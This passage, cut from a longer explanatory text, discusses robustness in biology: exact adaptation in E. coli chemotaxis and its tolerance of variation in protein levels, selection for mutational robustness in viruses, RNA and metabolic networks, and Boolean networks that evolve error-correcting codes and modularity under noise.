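The model also assumes that CheB acts only on active receptors. Suppose that CheB, working far below its top speed, also removes methyl groups from inactive receptors, at 5% of the rate for active ones. If attractant lowers the active fraction of methylated receptors from 0.5 to 0.1, the steady activity then falls by 28%. That is much less than the 80% fall without adaptation, but it is a large error for such a small loss of specificity. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2014) describes CheB as acting "preferentially" on active receptors, which allows for some action on inactive ones.

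### Varying the parameters in the model and in the cell

Barkai and Leibler simulated a fuller model, in which receptors had several methylation sites. They made 6,157 altered versions by randomly changing its nine rate constants and the total amounts of its three proteins, and exposed each version to a saturating dose of attractant. When every parameter went up or down by a factor of two, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Most rate constants could individually change by several orders of magnitude without disrupting adaptation. Adaptation time varied widely.

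The Biocircuits chapter describes adaptation as robust to a total parameter variation of four or five orders of magnitude. This total is the product of the changes in all the parameters, so the change in each one can be much smaller. For example, a total variation of 10,000 spread evenly over twelve parameters is a factor of about 2.2 for each.

Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, took the question to living cells in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR, put it back under a chemical switch, and so varied the amount of CheR about a hundredfold. They filmed swimming cells before and after adding aspartate, and defined precision as the steady tumbling rate without aspartate divided by the steady rate with it. As CheR went from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1, and the steady tumbling rate rose about threefold. Precision stayed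 at 1 to within experimental error, even at 50 times the normal level. They then changed other proteins:

| Change | Steady tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheY at 0.2 times normal | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
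| No CheZ | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Two receptors and CheR, B, Y and Z at 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

Cells whose CheB lacked the part that accepts phosphate also adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. This is strong evidence that the phosphate loop does not cause exact adaptation. Cells with no CheR did not tumble and could not adapt. The circuit therefore still adapts without CheZ, which lies outside the integrator, but not without CheR, which the integrator needs.

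These results fit integral feedback well, but they can't distinguish exact adaptation from a close approximation. The errors range from 5% to 14%, and individual values in Biocircuits' digitised version of the CheR series range from 0.82 to 1.16. Each value is also an average over many cells, which could hide cells that adapt badly.

### How much protein numbers vary

Barkai and Leibler gave two reasons to expect a robust mechanism. First, bacterial populations differ genetically in ways that may change the circuit's parameters, yet many of them adapt. Second, genetically identical cells still adapt even though they differ in tumbling rate and adaptation time. In the model, these differences come from chance variation in the amounts of scarce proteins, especially CheR, which is assumed to number only about 200 molecules per cell.

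Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues measured the variation by attaching a fluorescent tag to CheY in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network* (2005). The standard deviation of the amount of CheY across genetically identical cells was 67% of the mean. Cells don't appear to break these proteins down actively, so an excess lasts until growth and division dilute it. A cell's protein numbers therefore stay roughly fixed for about a generation, far longer than the minutes that adaptation takes, so they act as parameters of the circuit.

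Much of this variation is shared because *E. coli* carries many of its chemotaxis genes in operons, groups of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single RNA message, so a burst of copying raises several proteins together. Kollmann and colleagues found that CheY and CheZ made from one message had a shared variation of 44% and an independent variation of 20%. In the numerical example above, raising CheR and CheB together by 44% leaves the set point at 1, because V_R and V_B grow in proportion, while raising CheR alone by 20% moves it to 1.5.

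Operons thus change which perturbations the circuit meets, without making it more tolerant of a given one. *Robust Signal Processing in Living Cells* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion algebraically. It shows that the pathway's output is sensitive to a change in CheR, CheB, CheY or CheZ alone but unaffected by the coordinated changes that come from shared mRNAs.

In *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* (2017), Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues measured single cells and found a second kind of variation. The activity of a single cell's circuit fluctuated strongly over time with no change in gene expression. They traced these faster fluctuations, which are state noise, to chance events in the adaptation enzymes and the receptors.

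### Which structure the variation explains

Kollmann and colleagues argued that selection acts on the steady level of CheY-P, and that precise adaptation is useless if it returns the cell to the wrong level. The motor responds so steeply to CheY-P that the level can differ from its best value by only about a third before the cell mostly tumbles or mostly swims straight. To test this, they raised the levels of all the chemotaxis proteins together, up to 6.6 times normal. The bacteria spread through soft agar about as well as before, and their motors spent about the same share of the time turning in the direction that causes tumbling.

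They then simulated four circuits with the measured variation and counted the cells whose CheY-P level stayed within the motor's range. The first was Barkai and Leibler's minimal design, in which CheY-P loses its phosphate on its own. The second added CheZ, so that a cell making more of every protein both attaches and removes phosphate faster. The third, which is the *E. coli* design, also required CheB to carry phosphate before it could act. The fourth added another loop from CheY-P to CheZ.

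The minimal design could not reproduce the experiment. The third and fourth designs kept the largest share of cells in range, and the fourth was more robust than the third. Kollmann and colleagues concluded that *E. coli* has the smallest design that is robust enough. That conclusion covers only the four designs they compared, and they had to choose some of the rate constants by optimisation.

All four designs adapt precisely through the same integral feedback, so comparing them gives a reason for CheZ and the phosphate loop to CheB, but not for the integrator. These extra parts help keep the set point from shifting, which the adaptation theorems don't require.

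Alon and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what matters to the cell. They noted that mutants with abnormal tumbling rates but normal adaptation steer about as well as ordinary cells, while mutants that adapt only partly steer badly. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a mutant's tumbling rate can change a good deal while its CheY-P remains in the working range. With the steeper of the two motor curves that Kollmann and colleagues used, a 12% rise in CheY-P triples the odds that a motor is turning clockwise, the direction that causes tumbling.

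The most direct evidence of selection comes from the coupling between protein levels. *Role of Translational Coupling in Robustness of Bacterial Chemotaxis Pathway* reports that the cells that spread most efficiently had more tightly coupled protein levels than the rest, and that expressing neighbouring genes from one mRNA improved chemotaxis. It also ranked possible gene orders by their robustness in simulations. The order found in *E. coli* ranked first when the levels of CheR and CheB were assumed to be 1.5 times as noisy as those of the more efficiently made proteins.

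*Bacillus subtilis* has two additional feedback loops, and *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2004) hypothesises that they buffer the circuit against mutations and variation in protein levels. In its model, the steady level of CheY-P barely depends on CheR and CheB.

### Protein variation and mutation as selective pressures

Protein numbers vary between cells in every generation, whereas a mutation in any particular gene is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell whose circuit fails leaves 10% fewer offspring. If protein variation would make the circuit fail in a third of all cells, cells with a design that tolerates this variation leave about 3% more offspring on average. If mutation causes the failure in one new cell in 100,000, tolerating the mutation increases offspring by one part in a million in that generation. Descendants that inherit the mutation also leave fewer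 offspring until selection removes them, but including them raises the benefit of tolerance to only about one part in 100,000.

A cell that tolerates variation in the amounts of its proteins can, for the same reason, tolerate some mutations. V_R is the number of CheR molecules multiplied by the speed of each, so a mutation that halves the speed has the same effect as halving the number. This tolerance does not extend to mutations that delete CheR or make CheB act on inactive receptors.

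### Departures from perfect adaptation

Neumann and colleagues measured adaptation to attractants across a range of concentrations. For every attractant, adaptation became less precise as the stimulus grew, most likely because the receptors began to run out of free methylation sites. Adaptation was unusually precise for aspartate, the attractant that Alon and colleagues mainly used.

Keegstra and colleagues exposed 54 cells to a large dose of a chemical relative of aspartate. On average, the cells recovered 79% of their earlier activity, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, and ten of them recovered half or less. Some of that spread must come from fluctuations within each cell, which make any single reading of its steady level uncertain. The average shortfall is harder to dismiss because it agrees with earlier measurements on whole populations. Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues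 (2010), in *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*, also found the time course of recovery difficult to reconcile with the models of precise adaptation then in use.

Errors in adaptation may do the cell little harm. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, cells with a precision as low as 60% climbed a gradient almost as fast as cells that adapted perfectly, though they gathered less tightly at its peak. Below about 60%, they did much worse. Neumann and colleagues speculate that imprecision could even help by keeping cells from collecting where serine and cysteine are harmful. At high concentrations these amino acids slow the growth of *E. coli*, and adaptation to them fails over the same range.

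The theorems' assumption that parameters vary therefore holds in evolution, where they vary substantially in every generation. The proofs also assume exact adaptation, but it is much less clear that selection ever required it.

A weaker argument may still apply. Chemotaxis needs a strong first response followed by a slow return, so that the cell has time to act on the signal. In the previous section's leaky integrator, z leaks away at rate e, so the integrator's memory has a lifetime of 1/e. If the output responds almost at once to changes in d and z, then returns with time constant T until a fraction r of the initial response remains, this lifetime equals T/r. Even with r = 0.4, the memory must last 2.5 times as long as the return. In this family of circuits, slow and fairly complete recovery therefore requires something close to an integrator, even if the recovery doesn't have to be exact.

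The integrator may also have evolved because it helps the cell steer. A single integrator leaves a persistent error when a disturbance keeps growing. For a bacterium swimming up a gradient, that error is the signal, because it keeps the cell's tumbling rate low for as long as the attractant level rises. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (2006) suggests viewing robust perfect adaptation as a consequence of robust sensing over time. Selection for measuring gradients could then have produced the integrator, and variation in protein numbers could have favoured versions that need no tuning. Separating the two pressures would require comparing lineages that evolved with different amounts of protein variation, which none of these studies did.

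## Selection for tolerance of mutations in evolving populations

Mutational robustness is the degree to which an organism's traits or fitness stay the same when its genes mutate. In *E. coli*, mutation puts far less pressure on the chemotaxis circuit than chance differences in protein numbers do. RNA viruses mutate much more often, and their mutation rate can determine which of two strains survives.

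### Why a population can favour tolerance

A mutation is neutral if it leaves fitness unchanged. For example, when an RNA molecule's function depends on the shape it folds into, changing one letter of its sequence may leave that shape intact, and so may then changing another. Two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations.

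Every genotype on a neutral network has the same fitness, so an individual gains nothing itself from having many neutral neighbours. Its descendants benefit, because more of those with new mutations survive. The survivors pass on whatever tolerance they inherited, so tolerant lineages slowly make up more of the population.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let f be an individual's fitness (its number of offspring per generation), U the average number of new mutations in each copy of the genome, and v the fraction of mutations that are neutral. Assume that all other mutations are lethal. If mutations occur independently, the number of lethal ones in a copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean U(1 − v), so a copy has none with probability exp(−U(1 − v)). If the survivors keep the same f and v, the family grows each generation by a factor of

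f·exp(−U(1 − v)).

Now let a fast but fragile genotype compete with a slow but tolerant one:

| Mutations per genome, U | Fast: f = 1.2, v = 0.2 | Tolerant: f = 1.0, v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.190 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 1.108 | 0.961 |
| 0.46 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.670 |

The two factors are equal when exp(0.4U) = 1.2, which gives U ≈ 0.46. Above that mutation rate, the tolerant genotype outcompetes the fast one, even though the fast one still produces 20% more offspring. Only the ratio of the factors determines which genotype prevails, so it doesn't matter that some are below 1. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as height on a landscape of genotypes, where the tolerant genotype sits on a lower but flatter peak.

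The mutation rate also limits how much tolerance can raise growth. Raising v from 0 to 1 multiplies growth by exp(U), or about 1 + U when U is small. *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (Montville, Froissart and colleagues, 2005) uses an estimate of 0.067 harmful mutations per generation for the bacterial virus φ6, so complete tolerance could raise its growth by about 7%. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates for *E. coli* that range from one mutation in 10,000 genome copies to one in 200. Even at the highest rate, tolerating every mutation would raise growth by only 0.5%. *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, so tolerating every mutation in an average gene would raise growth by roughly one part in a million.

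Mutations that are harmful but not lethal do not raise this ceiling. In the standard theory for large populations, a mild mutation does less damage per generation but persists longer before selection removes it, so the total damage is about the same. Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, infer that selection for genetic robustness should depend on how many harmful mutations a gene can buffer, and hardly at all on how harmful each one is. Making mutations milder without making them neutral should therefore have no lasting benefit.

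### Population size and the shape of the network

In a small population, chance can swamp such slight advantages. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how large a population must be. Their model has M individuals, each of which mutates with probability μ per generation, on a neutral network surrounded by genotypes of much lower fitness. When the population is very large and has settled down, the share P_s of individuals at genotype s satisfies

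D·P_s = the sum of P_t over all neutral neighbours t of s,

where D is the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. This is an eigenvalue equation. D is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two genotypes are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, and the shares are the corresponding eigenvector.

Suppose a network has five genotypes, one at the centre and four around it that neighbour only the centre. Their average number of neutral neighbours is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. At equilibrium, a third of the population is at the centre and a sixth is at each outer genotype, so the average individual has 2 neutral neighbours.

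If Mμ is much less than 1, this concentration disappears. Almost all the time, every member of the population has the same genotype. Occasionally a neutral mutant appears and its descendants replace the rest by chance, which moves the whole population one step along the network. The population leaves well-connected genotypes more readily than poorly connected ones, but it also reaches well-connected genotypes more readily. These effects cancel, so over time the population visits every genotype equally often, and the average in the example falls back to 1.6.

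Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory by simulating RNA molecules 18 letters long that had to fold into a particular shape. The neutral network contained 51,028 sequences. Each sequence had 54 possible single-letter changes, of which between 1 and 24 were neutral, with an average of 12.0 across the network. With 10,000 molecules and a mutation probability of 0.1 or 0.5, the average number of neutral changes per molecule in the population settled near the predicted 15.7, whether the simulation started from a tolerant or a fragile sequence. When Mμ, the population size times the mutation probability, was below 1, the population average stayed close to 12.0, and it reached 15.7 only when Mμ was about 500.

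The equilibrium is the same at any mutation rate, provided that Mμ is large. A lower mutation rate lowers the ceiling on the benefit of tolerance, but selection for tolerance and the random spreading that opposes it weaken by the same factor, so the population reaches the same distribution more slowly. This balance requires all the genotypes to have exactly equal fitness. In the simulated RNA, selection raises the neutral fraction from 22% to 29%, which increases growth by about 0.7% at U = 0.1, so a sequence that copied itself 2% faster could outweigh this advantage.

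Proteins may also have room to become more robust to mutations. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same theory to a protein's neutral network and predicts that in a large population about 51% of single-letter changes to the gene would be neutral, which is more than the network's average.

Selection also requires heritable differences in tolerance. According to *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, no significant robustness develops on a network where nearly every genotype has the same number of neutral neighbours. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) finds that robustness cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. It adds that the usual summary of populations drifting towards well-connected genotypes omits much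 of how a network's shape determines the outcome.

A population on a tolerant network can also be outcompeted because it grows slowly at first. It often enters the network as a single mutant, perhaps at a poorly connected genotype, and loses many descendants before it reaches better-connected ones. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate more quickly*, take the long-run growth factor h to be f(1 − U(1 − v)), which is the earlier formula for small U. Once the population has settled, its average size after t generations is q·hᵗ times its starting size. The number q, which they call regularity, is at most 1 and is lower when more of the population dies during the initial spread.

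Two simulated networks had q = 0.25 and q = 0.70. If the first grew 1% faster per generation, it would take ln(0.70/0.25)/ln(1.01), or about 103 generations, to catch up. In an environment that changes every few dozen generations, the more tolerant network might never get ahead. In simulations of an RNA enzyme, the more regular variants had the largest populations despite lower growth rates.

*Costs and benefits of mutational robustness in RNA viruses* reports that tolerance of mutations lets a population store more neutral variation, which can speed up adaptation to a new environment, but that under certain conditions tolerance can slow it. This effect on adaptation could strengthen or weaken the selection for tolerance.

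### Competitions at high mutation rates

Wilke and colleagues (2001) tested survival of the flattest with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a single ancestor, with one population at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and in every pair the slower program won once the rate was high enough. By the growth formula, overcoming a 1.5-fold disadvantage takes a U of at least 0.41, even if the slow program tolerates every mutation and the fast one none.

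Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006), in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, explain the result by how often mutants arise. At low mutation rates, a population can maintain a very fit genotype even if most mutations would greatly reduce its fitness, because few offspring carry them. At high rates, most offspring carry mutations, so the fitness of the genotype's mutants matters more than its own.

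Codoñer and colleagues (2006) found the same reversal in viroids, tiny RNA molecules that infect plants and encode no proteins. According to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, one species multiplied faster, while in the other a larger share of single mutations left the RNA's predicted fold unchanged. The fast species won in ordinary plants, but the tolerant one won in plants exposed to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. In the model's best fit to the data, shown in the study's figure *Results from the Simulation Model of Competing Bit String Populations*, a mutation reduced fitness by 33% in the fast species and 5% in the tolerant one, and ultraviolet light raised the mutation rate about fourfold, from 0.016 to 0.063. These values were fitted rather than measured, and the two species may respond differently to ultraviolet light for reasons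 other than mutation tolerance.

*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports the most thorough test, which used two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, a virus that infects animal cells. The researchers grew populations A and B under the same conditions for about 100 generations, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 viruses from each. A contained the fittest viruses but also many unfit ones, and its variance in log fitness was 2.05, compared with 0.23 in B. B also carried about twice as many mutations in the two regions sequenced. B's fitness varied less even though it had more mutations, which suggested that it was more tolerant of them.

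Without a mutagen, A outgrew B. As the dose of the mutagen 5-fluorouracil rose, A's advantage shrank, and B won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. The trend was the same with a second mutagen and in competitions between single clones from the two populations. Sanjuán and colleagues also started 24 lines from each population and passed them through tiny bottlenecks for about 25 generations, so that selection could hardly remove harmful mutations. A's lines lost much more fitness than B's.

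These lines also raise a difficulty for the theory. The estimated rates of harmful mutation, 0.062 per generation in A and 0.112 in B, did not differ significantly. B's harmful mutations were milder, lowering fitness by 6% on average compared with 44% in A. According to the standard theory, milder effects alone should give B no lasting advantage. Sanjuán and colleagues conclude that the theory fails at high mutation rates because it leaves out multiple mutations and back mutations.

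The length of the competitions may also explain the discrepancy. The theory describes a population in which mutation and selection are in balance. Just after a mutagen raises the mutation rate, average fitness falls each generation by roughly the number of extra harmful mutations times the harm each does, so A falls behind faster. Mutations that reduce fitness by 6% take about 1/0.06, or 17, generations to build up to their full effect, and a short competition can end before then.

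Sanjuán and colleagues showed that a tolerant population can outcompete a less tolerant one, but not that selection for tolerance had made B tolerant, because A and B had different histories before the experiment. There also seems to be a limit to how much tolerance a virus can evolve under treatment. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* simulated RNA populations and concluded that they could not evolve enough tolerance to offset a large rise in mutation rate. It cites work in which a mouse virus grown with a low dose of 5-fluorouracil died out every time researchers then exposed it to five times that dose.

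### Three explanations of mutational robustness

Even organisms that rarely mutate can tolerate many mutations. Yeast, for example, has roughly 6,000 genes, most of which can be deleted individually without killing it. Libiseller-Egger and colleagues group the proposed explanations into three kinds. Selection may favour tolerance of mutations directly. Tolerance may be a by-product of selection for coping with changes in the environment or with noise. Or it may be an intrinsic property of complex networks that arises without selection for robustness.

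The φ6 experiment by Montville and colleagues is the best evidence for direct selection in a living organism. When several viruses infect one cell, they share proteins, so a virus with a damaged gene can use proteins made by the others. This should weaken selection for tolerance in the virus's own genome. The experiment used six populations that had evolved from a single clone for about 300 generations. In three populations, about 97% of infected cells contained more than one virus. In the other three, almost none did.

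Researchers took ten viruses from each population and put each line through 20 single-virus bottlenecks, enough to fix about one mutation per line. Fitness changed less, and varied less between lines, in viruses that had evolved without sharing cells. The two groups had been equally fit before the bottlenecks, and the more tolerant group did not mutate less. Sharing cells therefore affected how tolerant the genomes became. Selection may have increased tolerance in the viruses that did not share cells, or stopped maintaining it in those that did. Lenski and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of tolerance in the viruses that shared cells.

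Sexual reproduction may widen the scope for direct selection. Lenski and colleagues describe two computer studies in which sexual populations evolved greater tolerance of single mutations than asexual ones, although both mutated at the same rate. Sex combines each gene with variants that arose in other genomes, exposing it to many more genetic changes than new mutation alone would.

The by-product account starts from the fact that mutations are rare, whereas temperature, food and protein numbers vary in every generation. An organism that copes with this variation benefits at once, and the mechanism that lets it cope may also reduce the effects of some mutations, as in the chemotaxis circuit. Spare enzyme capacity, for instance, helps both on a cold day and after a mutation that slows the enzyme.

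Lehner's data from yeast deletion strains fit the by-product account well. Strains' sensitivity to environments correlated with their sensitivity to mutations at 0.39, and at 0.34 when Lehner excluded environments containing added chemicals, some of which may act much like gene deletions. Strains with more noise, measured as variation in cell shape, were also more sensitive to mutations, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.48 depending on the data set. But a gene that buffers both mutations and non-genetic changes would produce these correlations whichever of the two selection had acted on. The main argument for the by-product account is therefore that mutation is the weaker pressure.

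The RNA simulations strongly support the intrinsic account. At equilibrium, the average molecule had 15.7 neutral neighbours, compared with an average of 12.0 across all sequences that fold into the right shape. Selection for tolerance among these sequences added only 3.7, so most of the tolerance came from the way sequence determines shape.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Proulx and colleagues looked for signs of direct selection in yeast. For more than 5,000 genes, they measured how steady each gene's activity stayed across 35 environments, across strains with deleted genes, and across 30 wild strains. All three measures correlated, as the by-product account predicts. But the two genetic measures still had a correlation of 0.15 after the team controlled for steadiness across environments. Activity was also steadier under genetic change for genes whose proteins are central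 in the protein interaction network, where they could buffer mutations in many partners.

Proulx and colleagues concluded from this that the by-product account can't be the whole explanation and that direct selection has played a part. The first conclusion is more secure than the second. The correlations with network position were between 0.07 and 0.11, so position accounts for at most about 1% of the differences between genes. A central gene might also be steady because of how the network is wired, which would support the intrinsic account. Proulx and colleagues also expected the genes under the strongest selection to be the steadiest across environments, but those genes varied more on two measures. They suggest that these genes vary because the cell needs different amounts of their products in different conditions.

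Experiments on viruses support the by-product account more directly. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche...* (Butković, González and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Domingo-Calap and colleagues evolved the bacterial virus Qβ under repeated pulses of heat. The viruses that evolved heat tolerance also tolerated random mutations better than control viruses did. In this experiment, tolerance of mutations followed selection for heat tolerance, an order of events that correlations between yeast genes can't show.

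Butković and colleagues' own experiment is less convincing. They compared a strain of turnip mosaic virus with a descendant that had adapted to thale cress over twelve passages, and scored how soon and how widely each caused disease in groups of twelve plants. Treatment with a mutagen cut the adapted strain's score by 82%, from 7.33 to 1.33. The original strain's score fell by 71%, from 1.17 to 0.33, which was not statistically significant, and they judged this strain more robust. But the original strain infected the plants so poorly even without the mutagen that its score could not fall much, and the difference between the two percentage falls is small. Its scores also varied less across temperatures, but that comparison has the same weakness.

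Libiseller-Egger and colleagues tested the by-product account on computer models of metabolism from 489 strains of bacteria and fungi. They reasoned that if selection for living in varied environments produces tolerance of mutations, strains that can live on more foods should survive the loss of more reactions. They gave each reaction a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and calculated the probability that the network could no longer support growth.

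The number of usable carbon sources made no difference to the failure probability within any group of related strains. Most *E. coli* models had the same failure probability, 2.87%, although their number of usable carbon sources ranged from 167 to 186. Each additional carbon source came with about three more reactions, most of which only carried it into the cell. The added reactions rarely provided a substitute for an essential reaction. Few essential reactions belong to carbon metabolism, and amino acid synthesis, which has less redundancy, mattered more.

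This is good evidence against the version of the by-product account in which a varied diet creates tolerance. It does not test selection for coping with heat or with noise in protein numbers. The models represent each reaction only as present or absent, so they omit the spare enzyme capacity and regulation through which such selection would most likely act.

Each explanation probably matters more in some organisms than in others. In RNA viruses, mutation is frequent enough for direct selection for robustness to matter, and the φ6 experiment suggests that it does. In bacteria and yeast, the maximum benefit of robustness is so small that by-products and intrinsic tolerance probably account for most of the robustness observed.

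### The structures that tolerate mutations

Redundancy is the most familiar structure that provides tolerance of mutations. A second copy of a gene can compensate for a damaged one, and so can a second set of chromosomes. But replicating extra copies takes resources, and RNA viruses have small genomes with little room for them. φ6 viruses that share a cell supply spare copies for one another.

Metabolism can distribute a function over several pathways without duplicating any part. Libiseller-Egger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six reactions that makes the material for growth. The network survives the loss of reaction 1 or reaction 2, but not both, because each lies on a route that can replace the other. Losing reaction 6 is fatal because every route passes through it.

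Some genes may buffer the effects of mutations in many others. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, discuss chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold and can sometimes rescue mutant ones. When researchers impaired the chaperone Hsp90 in fruit flies, eye defects appeared in one strain and wing defects in another, because each strain carried different hidden mutations. Extra GroEL, another chaperone, improved growth in bacteria burdened with mutations but not in their unmutated ancestors. Critics reply that disabling almost any gene might reveal hidden variation, and that doing so doesn't show that the gene evolved to buffer mutations.

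A genotype can also tolerate mutations because of its position on a neutral network, without any part dedicated to tolerance. The simulated RNA molecules were only 18 letters long and had no spare genes or chaperones, so tolerant and fragile molecules differed only in their sequences.

Proofreading lowers the number of mutations instead of making them less harmful. It resembles the operons of *E. coli*, which change the variation that the chemotaxis circuit is exposed to. Sanjuán and colleagues note that poliovirus evolved more accurate copying when researchers treated it with a mutagen. The same pressure can therefore lead to either greater tolerance of mutations or more accurate copying.

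None of these structures is required, unlike the integrator in the adaptation theorems. Selection for mutational robustness favors a higher average chance of survival, which can come from a spare gene, an alternative pathway, a chaperone or a better position on a neutral network. One can replace another, as when shared proteins in φ6 made tolerance in the virus's own genome less necessary.

A stricter requirement would be that a metabolism survive the loss of any single reaction. Every essential step would then need an alternative, though the requirement would not determine which one. Cells do not meet this requirement. In one model of *E. coli* growing on glucose, 293 reactions have no substitute, and losing any of them stops growth.

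## Boolean networks evolved under noise

Organisms that cope well with noise often tolerate mutations too, but in living populations it is hard to tell which pressure produced which tolerance. In a simulation, researchers can turn noise on or off and keep everything else the same. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) did this with Boolean networks, which began as simple models of gene regulation.

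### How a Boolean network computes AND

A Boolean network is a set of nodes, each with the value 0 or 1. Each node takes input from a few nodes, and its truth table lists its next value for every combination of input values. A node with three inputs has a table with eight rows. All the nodes update at once, and their new values are used in the next update.

To make a network compute AND, McCourt and colleagues set two input nodes to the input values and every other node to 0. They let the network run for a number of steps and then read an output node, which should be 1 only if both inputs were 1. The number of steps varied slightly between runs, so the network had to hold its answer. After every update except the last, noise flipped each node's value with a probability of about 0.01.

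The network's wiring and truth tables are its parameters and make up its genome. The noise changes only the nodes' current values, not these parameters, so it is state noise.

Each population started from random networks. Mutations changed entries in the truth tables, added connections or removed them. Selection favoured networks with a low output error, the probability of a wrong answer averaged over the noise and the possible inputs. The AND networks had eight nodes with at most three inputs each. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible genomes for such networks, and a run covered about 10⁸ of them.

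### Codes that repair themselves

Holding an answer through several noisy steps is harder than computing it. If a node stores a bit by copying its own value at every step, and each copy has a 0.01 probability of flipping, the bit is wrong after ten steps with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰)/2, or about 9%.

An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy to repair damage. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2021), the sender repeats each bit three times, so that 01 becomes 000111. If noise turns this into 010110, a majority vote within each group of three still gives 01. The codewords for a single bit, 000 and 111, differ in three places, so their Hamming distance is 3. Codes with larger distances can correct more flips.

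A Boolean network has no separate receiver, so its own noisy nodes must correct errors. Suppose three nodes store the bit and each takes the majority value of all three at every step. The next update corrects a single flip. The memory fails only if noise flips at least two nodes in the same step, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Over ten steps, the risk of failure is about 0.3% instead of 9%.

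McCourt and colleagues evolved 150 populations for each of two tasks, AND and XOR (the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1), and included every population in the results. The physical error rate, which is the probability that noise flips a node, was 0.01. Over 80% of the evolved networks had an output error below this rate, and the median network's error was nearly ten times lower than it.

Most of the networks used codes, settling into a different pattern of node values for each answer. In a typical AND network, the patterns for 0 and 1 differed at all eight nodes, and after a node flipped, the network returned to its earlier pattern within one or two steps. In XOR networks, one node typically had the same value in both patterns. The fitness measure rewarded only correct answers, not the use of codes.

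### How a code absorbs mutations

McCourt and colleagues then mutated AND networks and counted a mutation as lethal if the network could no longer compute AND perfectly when there was no noise. Most mutations were lethal to networks without codes, but only a small percentage were lethal to networks with them. A network with a code was as likely to survive three successive truth-table mutations as a network without one was to survive a single mutation.

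The three-node memory shows how this can happen. Its nodes are A, B and C, with C as the output, and their truth tables have 24 entries in total. If a mutation changes A's response to 000 from 0 to 1, the state 000 becomes 100, the majority vote restores 000, and the cycle repeats. A is wrong at every other step, but B and C never change. The mutation acts like a recurring chance flip of A, which the majority vote already corrects. Only two of the 24 possible changes are lethal, those to C's own responses to 000 and 111, whereas changing either of the two entries in the self-copying node's truth table is lethal.

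The example also shows that the lethality test can miss damage to a network's error correction. The test measures only whether a mutated network still computes AND without noise. Under that condition, the three-node memory never uses 18 of its 24 entries, so changing one of them counts as harmless even if it weakens the network's ability to correct a flip.

McCourt and colleagues also claim that error correction makes further improvement easier, an effect they call "error correction enhanced evolvability". A population whose members survive more mutations can search more widely for a better code, so a little error correction should lead to more. As evidence, they report that the share of lethal mutations fell as the output error fell.

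That correlation is weak evidence for the claim, because a better code lowers both numbers whether or not it speeds up evolution. Selection also directly rewarded lower output error, which alone might explain why so many populations evolved codes. A better test would compare how quickly networks improve when they have equal output error but different tolerance of mutations. The result is hard to predict, since in RNA viruses tolerance of mutations can either speed up adaptation or slow it.

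### Modules that match the task

McCourt and colleagues also evolved networks for tasks that combined several computations. In the parallel task, a network had to compute two ANDs with separate inputs and outputs. Networks evolved with noise split into two disconnected halves, one for each AND, while those evolved without noise but with otherwise identical settings looked like random graphs. When the two ANDs shared an input, noise produced two modules joined only by the connections that carried the shared value.

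Noise may penalise both connections and size, because an error can spread along a connection from one part of a network to another, and every extra node is another place where an error can start. This explanation of the modules does not depend on the claim about evolvability. Earlier simulations had produced modules by selecting directly against connections, and noise may have a similar effect indirectly.

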